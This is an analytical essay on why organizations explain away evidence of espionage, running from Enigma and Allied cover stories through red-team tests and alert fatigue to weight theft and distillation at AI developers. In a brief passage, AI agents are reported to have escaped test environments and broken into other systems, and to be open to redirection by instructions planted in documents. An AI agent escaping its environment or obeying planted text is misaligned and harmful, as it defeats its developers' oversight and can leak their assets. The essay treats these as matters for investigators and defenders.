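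It is easy to judge people too harshly for getting used to anomalies. Engineers are supposed to learn from experience, most of the oddities they come to tolerate are harmless, and an organization that stopped for every one would never launch anything. But a month without signs of trouble is a much poorer test of a cipher than a shuttle flight is of its seals. Everyone will know if a seal fails completely, while an enemy who is reading the cipher may have good reasons to hide it.

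Habit does not fully explain the German case, because the staff were still noticing warning signs. Meyer reports that the navy reviewed its meetings at sea in 1943 and found that Allied forces had visited every one between 3 and 11 August, a marked change from the period before. The staff considered that their cipher might be broken, but treated this as only a "tentative" possibility.

### The price of a new cipher

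Replacing a cipher means issuing new machines or books to every ship and office and training people to use them, and they will make mistakes while they learn. Everyone can see it happening and may ask why it was necessary. A search for a traitor can begin with a few colleagues and a list of names, as the CIA's did in 1986 with a team of four. The search may later become far more expensive, as it did when the FBI pursued the wrong man for years, but nobody has to approve that expense at the beginning.

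Meyer observes that organizations generally adopt a completely new cipher system only after a shock. The British army changed all its systems after it captured a German radio reconnaissance company in North Africa in 1942. The Americans gave their military attaché in Cairo a cipher machine after discovering that the Germans had used his messages to help Rommel. In both cases, they had evidence of a leak to weigh against the burden of changing systems.

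Weick's story about the doctors suggests that people can also find a problem harder to believe in when they don't know how to deal with it. He thinks the doctors could not let themselves see child abuse until they knew what to do about it. The naval staff may likewise have found a stolen key list easier to believe in than a broken machine, because they could deal with a stolen list by sending out a keyword.

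The Admiralty's experience is evidence against this, because it lost confidence in Naval Cypher No. 3 even though the cipher was hard to replace. The German navy paid for a four-rotor machine and eventually for a separate key for each U-boat, while continuing to insist that nobody had broken Enigma. Cost seems to explain what organizations postpone better than it explains what they conclude. With Enigma, the conclusion often caused the delay, since officials saw no hurry to improve a machine they thought was secure.

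Germany finally ordered replacements early in 1945. It ordered 20,000 of one new cipher device and 10,000 of another, and assigned 15 toolmakers to speed up the work.

### How much of the error was the enemy's work?

The Allies often attributed information from decrypts to an imaginary agent in German headquarters, code-named Boniface, so that many of the people who handled it would not know its real origin. The rules let a commander act on it only if a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation or a bearing on a radio signal, could explain how he knew it.

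If no second source existed, the British could often create one by sending a reconnaissance flight. A crew that survived the attack would truthfully report that an aircraft had found them. The Germans would be wrong only about why the aircraft had come, and nothing the crew had seen could correct that mistake. As Thimbleby notes, such flights gave the Germans evidence that seemed to confirm Enigma's security.

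The Americans relied on radio bearings, sightings and a method of recognizing individual U-boat radio operators from recordings of their signals. Knowles says they never attacked without some supporting evidence, but admits it was sometimes thin. Once, several U-boats were due to meet a submarine tanker in a remote part of the South Atlantic, and he had a questionable aircraft sighting and a partial bearing that he could connect with the meeting. The Americans attacked and, as he remembered it, sank the tanker and two of the other U-boats. Rodger Winn, who ran the Admiralty's tracking room, sent him a dry signal that read "Too true to be good". The commander of a U-boat that escaped questioned the security of German communications, but the high command trusted its cipher and took no action.

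Such lapses suggest how much the cover stories achieved. When an attack had good cover, the Germans usually had an aircraft or a radio bearing to blame, and they worried much less than after an attack without it. Meyer traces both the navy's admission that the enemy had briefly read its U-boat ciphers in 1943 and its alarm over the *Brake* in March 1944 to attacks without cover. Even then, the navy suspected stolen or betrayed keys. The cover stories probably explain a good deal of the Germans' calm, but they explain much less of the belief that nobody could read Enigma without stealing something, because that belief survived when the cover failed. The comparison is only rough, since by 1944 the navy had many other reasons to be nervous.

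Some of the best cover for Allied codebreaking was accidental. In October 1941 Bletchley Park deciphered an order sending U-boats to a point exactly on the route of convoy SC 48, and the Allies turned the convoy south. As Beesly and colleagues reconstruct the episode, the plan was working until the early morning of 15 October, when U-553 ran into the convoy by chance on her way to join a new patrol line. U-boats sank nine ships and, on the 17th, torpedoed an American destroyer, the *Kearny*. To German headquarters it must have looked as though the Allies had no idea where the U-boats were. In his report of 18 October on the captured U-570, Maertens ruled out the possibility that the Allies were currently reading German messages.

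### Borrowed accounts and false flags

An intruder who signs in to a computer network with a stolen password automatically has the kind of cover that the British had to send up an aircraft to provide. The log correctly records that a real account with real permissions opened a file. Many intruders also use the administrative tools already on the machines, a practice security specialists call living off the land, so a search for hostile programs may find nothing. In 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had kept their access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, relying heavily on valid accounts and built-in tools.

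Intruders also leave false clues about their identity. The malicious software that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. That attack was sabotage, so the damage was obvious. A false identity doesn't hide an intrusion, so it can't clear the system of suspicion the way a reconnaissance aircraft helped to clear Enigma. But a company that believes it has caught an ordinary criminal may clean one server and miss the other ways back in that a spy service would probably have prepared.

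A U-boat crew couldn't tell whether a pilot was searching or already knew where to look. Intruders using a stolen account are easier to detect, because they usually have to do things the account's owner doesn't do, and logs can record both kinds of activity. The State Department caught the intruders in its email in 2023 by comparing the two.

The intruder's share of the blame therefore varies widely. Disguise had little to do with the main delay at SingHealth, where staff may have feared the embarrassment of a false alarm. It mattered far more at the Justice Department in 2020, where it kept specialists who were looking for the cause from finding it.

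## What do tests show about missed attacks and possible remedies?

The cases so far are known because someone eventually proved the compromise, so they are a poor guide to how often organizations miss an attack. Tests by red teams, authorized testers who attack a system as a real adversary would, provide better evidence because they count whether or not the defenders noticed anything. The testers know when they got in and what they did, so anyone can compare their record with what the defenders noticed and how they interpreted it.

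Because every test includes an attacker, tests can show how often defenders miss an attack, but not how often they are right when they blame a fault. A team that treated every crash as sabotage would pass every test but raise a false alarm whenever an ordinary fault caused a crash. Testing also gives staff another innocent explanation, since an odd login may belong to the testers. Red teams usually tell a few people in the organization, known as trusted agents, about the test, and defenders can ask them whether an event was part of it.

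### Crashes, a red light and a noisy intruder

For *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed tests of American weapon systems between 2012 and 2017. It read reports on weapons still in development and interviewed officials from nine programmes. Testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly every weapon, often with simple tools. Two testers got into one system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

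One team rebooted a system, briefly putting it out of action. The operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. This was reasonable, given how often it crashed. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 1,000, and an attack always crashes the system. If the system also crashes by itself one day in five, a crash raises the chance of an attack only to about 0.5 per cent. If it crashes by itself once a year, a crash raises the chance to about 27 per cent. The earlier mistake was letting the crashes continue without finding out what caused them.

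In another test, the intrusion detection system correctly identified the testers, but it was always "red", and the operators had stopped paying attention to it. Since it was red whether or not anyone was attacking, they could not use it to recognize an attack. It would be wrong to blame the operators for ignoring it, because someone else had presumably chosen or accepted the settings.

A third team was deliberately "noisy", making no attempt to hide, and nobody discovered it. In several tests the system's logs recorded what the testers did, but the operators did not review them, and one system had no written procedure for reviewing logs. An intruder's skill at disguise therefore can't explain every missed attack.

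Many officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never been tested, and pointed to the protective measures they had installed. Some officials whose systems had done badly in tests objected that the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. The testers and the National Security Agency replied that a real enemy would have far more time. One team had only 41 hours with a system, while an enemy could spend months or years on it.

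The officials reasonably objected that inside knowledge of a weapon's design made it easier for the testers to get in, but that knowledge doesn't explain why the operators failed to notice a noisy intruder. Programmes also didn't always fix the weaknesses that tests revealed. One team found that a programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses identified in an earlier assessment, and used the remaining ones to take control again.

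GAO left out many details to keep them secret. It also did not count how many tests produced each kind of failure, so its examples show that operators can dismiss or overlook a real attack for these reasons, but not how often they do.

### What CISA's testers could see

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team tests for organizations that request them, and can also test federal agencies without notice. It publishes few of the results. CISA (2023) describes a three-month test of a large critical infrastructure operator whose defences the agency considered mature. The testers first tried to avoid detection and then tried to provoke a response, but the organization did not detect their activity in either phase.

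A later test gives a better idea of what defenders do with the evidence. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes 13 events that the testers staged to see how another organization would react. These are some of them.

| What the testers did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sent out a gigabyte of mock sensitive data | A filter probably blocked the first attempt. The second succeeded, and hours later the defenders cut off the testers' access to that machine |
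| Locked several administrators out of their accounts | The accounts reopened within minutes, probably automatically, and CISA found no active response |
| Created administrator accounts on individual machines | Software removed the accounts' special privileges, but raised no alarm |
| Created accounts with control of the whole Windows network | Nobody noticed, because the relevant alert was switched off |
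| Ran programs on many machines from a compromised top-level account | No reaction |
| Put a well-known malicious file on a central server | Security software deleted it |
| Simulated ransomware, which locks files for money | Two of nine users reported it |

Software responded to several of the attacks by removing the immediate problem, which limits the damage but can also destroy the anomaly before anyone asks what caused it. According to CISA, the malicious file should have prompted an urgent investigation, because only someone who already had deep access could have put it on that server. In the same assessment, security software had stopped the testers' first phishing attempt and issued an alert, but nobody read the alert.

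Five of the nine users probably restarted their computers when the fake ransomware appeared. Another kept closing the program and carried on working. People do these things when a computer is malfunctioning, though CISA did not record what the users thought was wrong. The testers did not see all of the defenders' response, so the table may omit some reactions.

The defenders did much better once they knew there was something to find. The testers had got in through a hidden program on a web server, probably left behind by an earlier outside security test. The testers considered the program so dangerous that they had CISA send the organization an official warning. The defenders then investigated and removed the testers from all but four of the machines they had taken over. They also noticed that someone was using an important key at unusual times and for unusually long sessions. The defenders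 had the skill and records to catch much of the intrusion on those machines, but had not been looking. They did far worse on Windows computers, where they lacked suitable monitoring.

In 2023 the testers attacked a federal agency without warning its defenders and spent five months in its network. According to CISA, the agency's security software detected several of the testers' tools, but staff did not always review its alerts. Because of a fault, one of the testers' programs once sent out eight gigabytes of data in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag the traffic as unusual.

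Some system administrators did become suspicious and spent weeks searching for files and recording traffic, but the security team knew nothing about it. The testers could see what the administrators were doing, so they reinstalled their software somewhere else. Meanwhile, the agency's forensic team wrote an incident report that covered only the vulnerable servers the testers had entered first. It left out the administrators' inquiry, which was evidence that the intruders had spread. The agency had accepted that there had been a break-in but underestimated how far it extended, much as SK Telecom did after its unexpected restart.

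The forensic team also trusted file dates that the testers had altered, and so misjudged when the break-in happened. The defenders could have checked other timestamps that the testers had not changed. They also discussed the investigation using accounts on the compromised network. Robert Hanssen learned about the FBI's search for a spy in a similar way.

### One agency, two security teams

CISA tested an organization that provided government services and a water utility at the same time, using similar methods, and published the results on 25 August 2026. Because the methods were similar, the comparison is closer to an experiment than the earlier reports are.

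At the government organization, the testers sent phishing emails from an internal address and took over four workstations. They then took control of the network and reached sensitive systems undetected. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the testers read the security staff's email and saw low- and medium-severity alerts go unanswered. Thousands of false alarms, some rated more severe, had buried the real ones.

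The staff did look at one real alert, about a server that managed software on the organization's computers. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that they dismissed it as a false positive after they could not identify the server's owner. This is one of the clearest examples of explaining away in any of the tests. Not knowing who owns a server is about as likely during an attack as at any other time, so it should not have made them less suspicious. It was a reason to keep the alert open and find the owner.

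Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that the staff had no written procedure for passing on a doubtful case, so they tended to wait. They also worked in separate teams that could not see one another's alerts. The SingHealth inquiry had found similar uncertainty among staff and a similar lack of procedures.

At the water utility, three people clicked on malicious links, and the security team isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The test would have ended there, so the utility's trusted agents gave the testers a foothold to continue from. The testers then took control of the network too, and gained access to every employee's email in the cloud. The security team caught them again when they reached a computer that protected the industrial equipment.

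WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting its defenders act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget. WaterISAC shares security information among water companies, so it had reason to welcome the result, but CISA drew a similar lesson. The evidence comes from only two organizations, which differed in many ways. For example, the first phishing emails came from a trusted internal address at one and from outside at the other. The comparison supports clear authority and fewer false alarms as remedies, but it doesn't show how much either would help on its own.

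### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Experiments can isolate causes of missed attacks that red-team tests don't separate, such as the rarity of attacks. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

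In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) looked for the same effect in computer security. They gave people a simulated office job with 300 emails to handle. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the emails, depending on the group, and were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1 per cent group. People in that group saw only three attacks each, so the results are weak evidence of any one person's ability. Office email is also easier to judge than a set of alerts spread over several weeks.

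Sawyer and Hancock call the result a prevalence paradox, because a filter that stops most attacks makes the remaining ones rarer and people worse at spotting them. They also consider that a defender might use the effect against an adversary's operators. A filter can still reduce the number of attacks that succeed, even though people miss a larger share of those that reach them. Suppose 100 attacks arrive, and people miss them at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found. Without a filter, they might miss seven. With a filter that stops 95, they might miss 30 per cent of the remaining five, which is one or two.

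False alarms cause a related difficulty. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people working in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organization's alerts, and ran a broader study with 21. Participants reported very high rates of false alarms. Most of these had what the researchers call benign triggers: the alarm correctly detected the activity it was designed to detect, but the activity was legitimate. For example, an administrator might run a powerful tool late at night that an intruder would also use.

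The study was small and recorded what people thought about their alerts, so the 99 per cent in its title is not a measured rate. But it helps show why analysts explain alerts away. An analyst whose alerts mostly have benign triggers spends the day finding innocent explanations, and most of them are true. This trains the analyst to clear alerts quickly but does little to teach them to recognize the one that needs more work. A better detector would not necessarily help, because the alarms are already accurate and what the analyst lacks is information about who is running the tool that set them off, and why.

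One possible remedy is to give security teams staged attacks every week, so that attacks are less rare. Airports similarly project images of imaginary weapons onto X-ray screens to keep screeners alert. The experiments on rarity support this indirectly, but they don't show that practice on staged attacks would help analysts recognize a patient spy, whose methods may look nothing like the exercises. The federal agency's defenders were used to catching their in-house red team, but CISA's testers used different methods and got past nearly all of the agency's detection rules.

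### Letting AI sort the alerts

AI systems don't get bored, and security teams have adopted them quickly. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of security operations centres use AI tools, but only 36 per cent have built them into a defined workflow. Elastic, which sells security software, warns about analysts who accept "confident, well-formatted outputs" without challenging them. The warning is plausible, but these figures don't show how often the tools are wrong.

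Singh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts put to an AI model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding technical records and improving their writing, and kept the important decisions for themselves. The analysts in the study used older models, so analysts may delegate more now. The study did not test whether an AI system would close a real alert.

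Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of how well a system catches attacks, because real attacks are so rare that a system could close every alert and still be right nearly every time. Comparing the system's decisions with those of human analysts doesn't help much either, because the system would get credit for closing alerts that the analysts had wrongly closed.

To test how many real attacks the AI system closes, a red team can stage some of known origin. If the system closes none of 20 staged attacks, it could still be closing up to 14 per cent of such attacks, at 95 per cent confidence. If it closes none of 60, that upper limit falls to about 5 per cent. These limits apply only to attacks like the staged ones, and several alerts from a single intrusion should not count as separate trials.

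An AI system also depends on the organization's records. If nobody had recorded who owned the government organization's server, it would have faced the same gap as the analysts. It could be useful if it kept the alert open and asked people until someone identified the owner. If it had learned from the analysts' past decisions, though, it might well close the alert faster than they did.

### Comparing explanations on paper

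The analysis of competing hypotheses is the best-tested remedy for biased judgment, but also one of the most disappointing. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, developed it to stop analysts from looking only for support for the explanation they already favour. Analysts list all the plausible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then mark how well each item fits each explanation. They choose the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour.

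The grid might have helped the German naval staff. They would have had to consider a broken cipher alongside radar, betrayal and chance, and to look at all four of their cases together. They would also have been more likely to notice evidence that fitted every explanation and so gave no reason to prefer one.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method by randomly assigning 50 intelligence analysts to use it or work without it on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

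In a second comparison, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) similarly found that analysts using the method better judged which information was useful, but reached slightly less accurate conclusions than analysts not trained in it. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) later found that neither this method nor a step-by-step version of Bayes's rule improved accuracy or helped people deal with related pieces of evidence. The German staff also had difficulty with related evidence, since a new Allied radar could have caused several incidents.

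These experiments used short problems with known answers. They did not test whether the grid would make staff consider an explanation they would rather leave out. That possible benefit is the main reason to recommend the grid here, but little more than common sense supports it.

Mandel and colleagues got much better results with a simpler procedure. They first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. For example, an analyst might give captured keys 60 per cent, radar 40 and a broken cipher 30, for a total of 130. Subtracting 10 points from each leaves 50, 30 and 20. They then averaged the estimates of several analysts. Together, the two steps reduced the average error by 61 per cent.

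Averaging would also have let a minority view influence the decision. Suppose Dönitz had put the chance of a broken cipher at 40 per cent, and Maertens and Stummel had each put it at 1 per cent. The average is 14 per cent, far above the 2 per cent threshold for replacing the cipher in the earlier example. But averaging removes only the errors that people do not share. If all three had been sure that nobody could read Enigma without stealing something, their average would have been just as wrong.

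### Bringing in someone from outside

The evidence for independent review is mostly anecdotal, though some of the anecdotes are good. At the organization in CISA's 2024 report, the security team told management that software on a web server was outdated and dangerous, but management accepted the risk. The team then invited outside researchers to look for weaknesses, and one of them broke in through that software. The team won support for a protective filter only after the break-in demonstrated the risk it had already reported.

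However, the security team set the filter to monitor for attacks but not block them, and nobody properly tested whether it had solved the problem. CISA's testers found the weakness still there, which shows that an outside review can prompt an organization to act without ensuring that the action works.

Other cases give mixed evidence on whether outside review helps. Pressure from the Cyber Safety Review Board led Microsoft to correct its account of the stolen key. But the CIA received an outside assessment in 1986 that it was failing to recognize traitors, and it changed little. The officials who spoke to GAO could question independent test results because they disliked the test conditions. A reviewer who can only advise may be in little better a position than Dönitz was.

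These cases don't show how often reviewers are wrong. An outsider may misunderstand the system, or feel pressure to find something after weeks of work. Testing can also do harm. An earlier assessment apparently left behind the hidden program that let CISA's team in. The evidence for using outsiders is strongest when they attack the system themselves, because a successful attack is hard to dispute, and weaker when they review other people's conclusions.

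### Decoys in practice

In August 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, looked into a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts for computer time, which could easily have passed for an ordinary fault. He found that an intruder was using the laboratory's machines to search for military information. The telephone companies needed the intruder to stay connected long enough for them to trace the call, so Stoll planted bogus files about a missile defence project. The intruder spent a long time copying them, and the trace led to Hanover in West Germany.

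One of the planted files invited readers to write for more documents, and some months later a man in Pittsburgh did. The project existed only in those files, so his letter was strong evidence that someone had passed their contents on. Investigators eventually established that the intruder and his associates had been selling material to the KGB. Stoll already knew he had an intruder, but the decoy helped him find out where the intruder was and who might be interested in what he took.

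*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter et al., 2021) analyses an experiment in which more than 130 professional testers attacked a network. The experimenters varied whether the network contained decoy systems and whether they told the attackers to expect deception. Behaviour changed most when decoys were present and the attackers knew about the deception. This is good evidence that decoys can hinder skilled attackers, but it does not show that a commander or company executive would believe a decoy's alarm.

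Alerts from decoys should be easier to believe than most, because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch a decoy, though backup programs and curious employees may do so anyway. A decoy may also fail to raise an alert during an intrusion, either because a careful intruder suspects a trap or because the alert isn't working. In the test with the 13 staged events, someone had switched off the organization's alert for the creation of powerful new accounts. The alert worked when the testers repeated the event after it had been turned back on. An organization that relies on decoys needs to touch one from time to time and check that somebody responds.

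### PURPLE DRAGON

During the Vietnam War, American eavesdroppers discovered that the enemy often received warnings before air raids. Spies and broken ciphers were the obvious explanations, but a study called PURPLE DRAGON, which the American command in the Pacific ran in 1966 and 1967, started with the operations themselves. Its teams followed operations from the first plans to the return of the aircraft and asked at each stage what an enemy could see or hear.

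Much of the trouble came from routine arrangements that nobody regarded as secret. For example, B-52 bombers needed reserved airspace, and civilian air traffic controllers in the region received their flight details before the aircraft arrived. Units also used the radio in predictable ways. An investigator looking for a traitor or testing a cipher could have worked perfectly and still missed all of this. The teams recommended changes, and the American military permanently adopted the approach under the name operations security.

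Many of the inquiries described earlier divided the evidence among specialists in ciphers, radar or counterintelligence. Surveying the whole operation helps with this weakness, but it could also produce a new innocent explanation. Finding that the enemy can learn about raids from flight plans doesn't show that the ciphers are secure, just as finding the Rotterdam radar didn't show that Enigma was secure.

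The Americans could guard against this mistake by continuing to listen after they made a change. If the enemy's warnings continued, there was another leak to find. Official accounts credit the changes with reducing the warnings and helping more reconnaissance drones return. This evidence is better than anecdote, but it only compares results before and after the changes, during a war in which tactics and enemy defences were also changing. The teams did not leave a similar set of operations unchanged for comparison.

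## What would counter the pattern at AI developers?

A spy at a company that develops advanced AI would probably look first for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove its safety restrictions. The company's training methods may be as valuable, since a rival that knows which experiments failed doesn't have to repeat them. An adversary could learn from the company's plans when the next model will appear, what it can do and which weaknesses the security team hasn't fixed.

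Weights are the easiest of these to guard because they are so large. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up about a terabyte. If the computers that hold it can send out only 100 kilobytes a second, copying it takes nearly four months. At 10 megabytes a second, it takes a little over a day. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data in this way. A training method is harder to guard because it may fit on one page or in an employee's memory.

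### Three anomalies and their explanations

| Anomaly | Innocent explanations | Hostile explanations | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual account reads all of a model's weights at night | An experiment, or an AI agent's assigned task | Theft by an intruder, an insider or an agent under someone else's control | Where the data went, and whether anyone had recorded the job beforehand |
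| A new account sends a burst of queries | A large customer, or researchers running tests | Copying of the model's answers to train a rival | Whether other accounts share its payment details, timing and questions |
| A rival's model suddenly improves | Skill, new staff or more computing power | Stolen weights or methods, or copied answers | The developer's own records, and the rival's weights if it publishes them |

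Computers read a model's weights every time they load it, so complete reads happen constantly at a large developer. Suppose 200 reads a year look unusual, and one of these every five years is a real theft. Each unusual read then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a theft. Suppose also that thieves send data to an unapproved machine 90 per cent of the time, and innocent jobs do so 2 per cent of the time. If investigators find that an unusual read sent data to an unapproved machine, the chance of theft rises to about 4 per cent. An experiment is still much more likely, but a 4 per cent chance of theft is high enough to justify disconnecting the machine while someone investigates.

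"An AI agent did it" is a new way to attribute evidence of espionage to an ordinary fault. It is easy to believe because in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. But agents act on the text they read, so an outsider can sometimes redirect one by planting instructions in a web page or document. Even after establishing that an agent copied the weights, investigators still need to find out whose purpose it was serving. The agent's own account of its task isn't independent evidence, since the planted text may have shaped that too. Investigators need to know who assigned the task, everything the agent read, and where it sent the copy.

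A burst of queries may be an attempt at distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, but on 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the warning signs the agencies gave, including new accounts that go straight to maximum use, groups of accounts with similar payment details, and thousands or millions of queries on a single topic.

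Most of these signs also fit a legitimate customer. A firm that launches a product may go from no queries to its limit within an hour, and a firm with 50 engineers may pay for all their accounts with one card. The agencies also described resellers, known as transfer stations, that pass on requests and hide who sent them. A developer may see one account behaving slightly oddly when the same operator is using hundreds of others, some at competing companies. The first good evidence may therefore come from outside the developer. In 2024, according to the law and policy site Just Security, researchers at Microsoft saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface.

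The agencies advised developers to give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that any customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

A developer could instead test its suspicion without making the customer's service worse. It could pick 20 obscure questions that the suspected accounts have asked, write ten equally good answers to each, and choose at random which answer those accounts receive. A rival's model that wasn't trained on those answers would match about two of the 20 choices by luck, and would match eight or more only about once in 2,400 tries. A high score would be strong evidence of copying, provided nobody had published the answers online, but a low score would be weaker evidence against it, because a copier can reword what it collects.

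### How much does copying explain?

The six companies accused in September were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. The agencies were more cautious about the state's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the charges as an attack on China's AI development.

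Whether the companies copied answers is a separate question from whether copying explains their progress. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, quotes a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In July, researchers had objected that the claims about Kimi K3 lacked evidence, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026). The September advisory gave much more detail, but outsiders cannot check the account records behind it.

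The number of queries doesn't settle the matter, because the same number could be a trivial addition at one stage of training and a very large one at another. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives the figures from an earlier accusation by Anthropic, which attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with its models to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. If each of MiniMax's exchanges came to 2,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), the total would be 26 billion, less than 0.3 per cent of the ten trillion or more tokens on which developers commonly train a large model. But the later stages of training need far less data. In one project that AsiaOne describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and made 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train an Alibaba model further.

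Interconnects considers DeepSeek's recorded use of Claude too small to matter much, but says that Moonshot and MiniMax used it far more widely. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that copied answers help a model start to reason but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at blocking the practice. If developers cut off the copying and Chinese models keep improving at the same rate, Kratsios will look wrong. If progress slows, it will be harder to argue that distillation helped only a little, though a chip shortage could also be the cause.

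A developer that wonders whether someone has stolen its weights can learn little from a rival's success. Judging whether a rival's progress is sudden requires a baseline. In figures that include models from December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A company that moves from ten months behind to five is still within that range. How Chinese companies stay this close still needs explaining, because Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.AI) combined. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists espionage among several possible explanations, along with home-grown talent and data, smuggled chips, distillation, bought training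 environments, and researchers who return to China.

AI developers could come to rely on distillation as an explanation, much as the German navy relied on radar. Both are real causes that explain some of the evidence, but distillation doesn't show that the weights are safe. If the rival publishes its weights, a developer can compare them with those of its own model, because a lightly altered copy would probably still resemble the original. A thief could defeat that comparison by running the stolen model in private and training a new one on its answers.

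### Linwei Ding's notes

The best-documented theft from an AI developer involved confidential files, not model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), alleges that he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded more than 500 of them. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network but did not notice these at the time.

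The Wire China describes Ding as a diligent notetaker who had recorded his work, his private life and the contents of a self-help book since his first day at the company. Someone who checked only whether he usually took notes would have found nothing odd, but his uploads to a personal account were a stronger sign.

Ding was in China from October 2022 to March 2023 and met investors there on behalf of a start-up that had offered him a job. Meanwhile, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the door of his Google office to make it look as if he was at work. Google compared badge records with login locations to catch intruders, so the false scans undermined that check.

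On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Six days later he told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He then signed a statement that he had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies" of Google's non-public information. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. It searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads 19 months after the first one.

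Google questioned the right person, Ding, within a week, and his answer was plausible, since people do keep samples of their work. But Google tested the answer mainly by having him sign it, although the company already had records that would have contradicted him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he downloaded them after Google had accepted his assurance.

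In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as saying the evidence suggested only that Ding "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. Prosecutors needed to prove whom Ding meant to help to convict him of espionage, but Google could have closed his accounts without knowing that.

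### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of how the company designed its technology. *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (Insurance Journal, 2024) adds that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. According to Fortune (2024), they also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, and the hacker was not thought to have ties to a foreign government.

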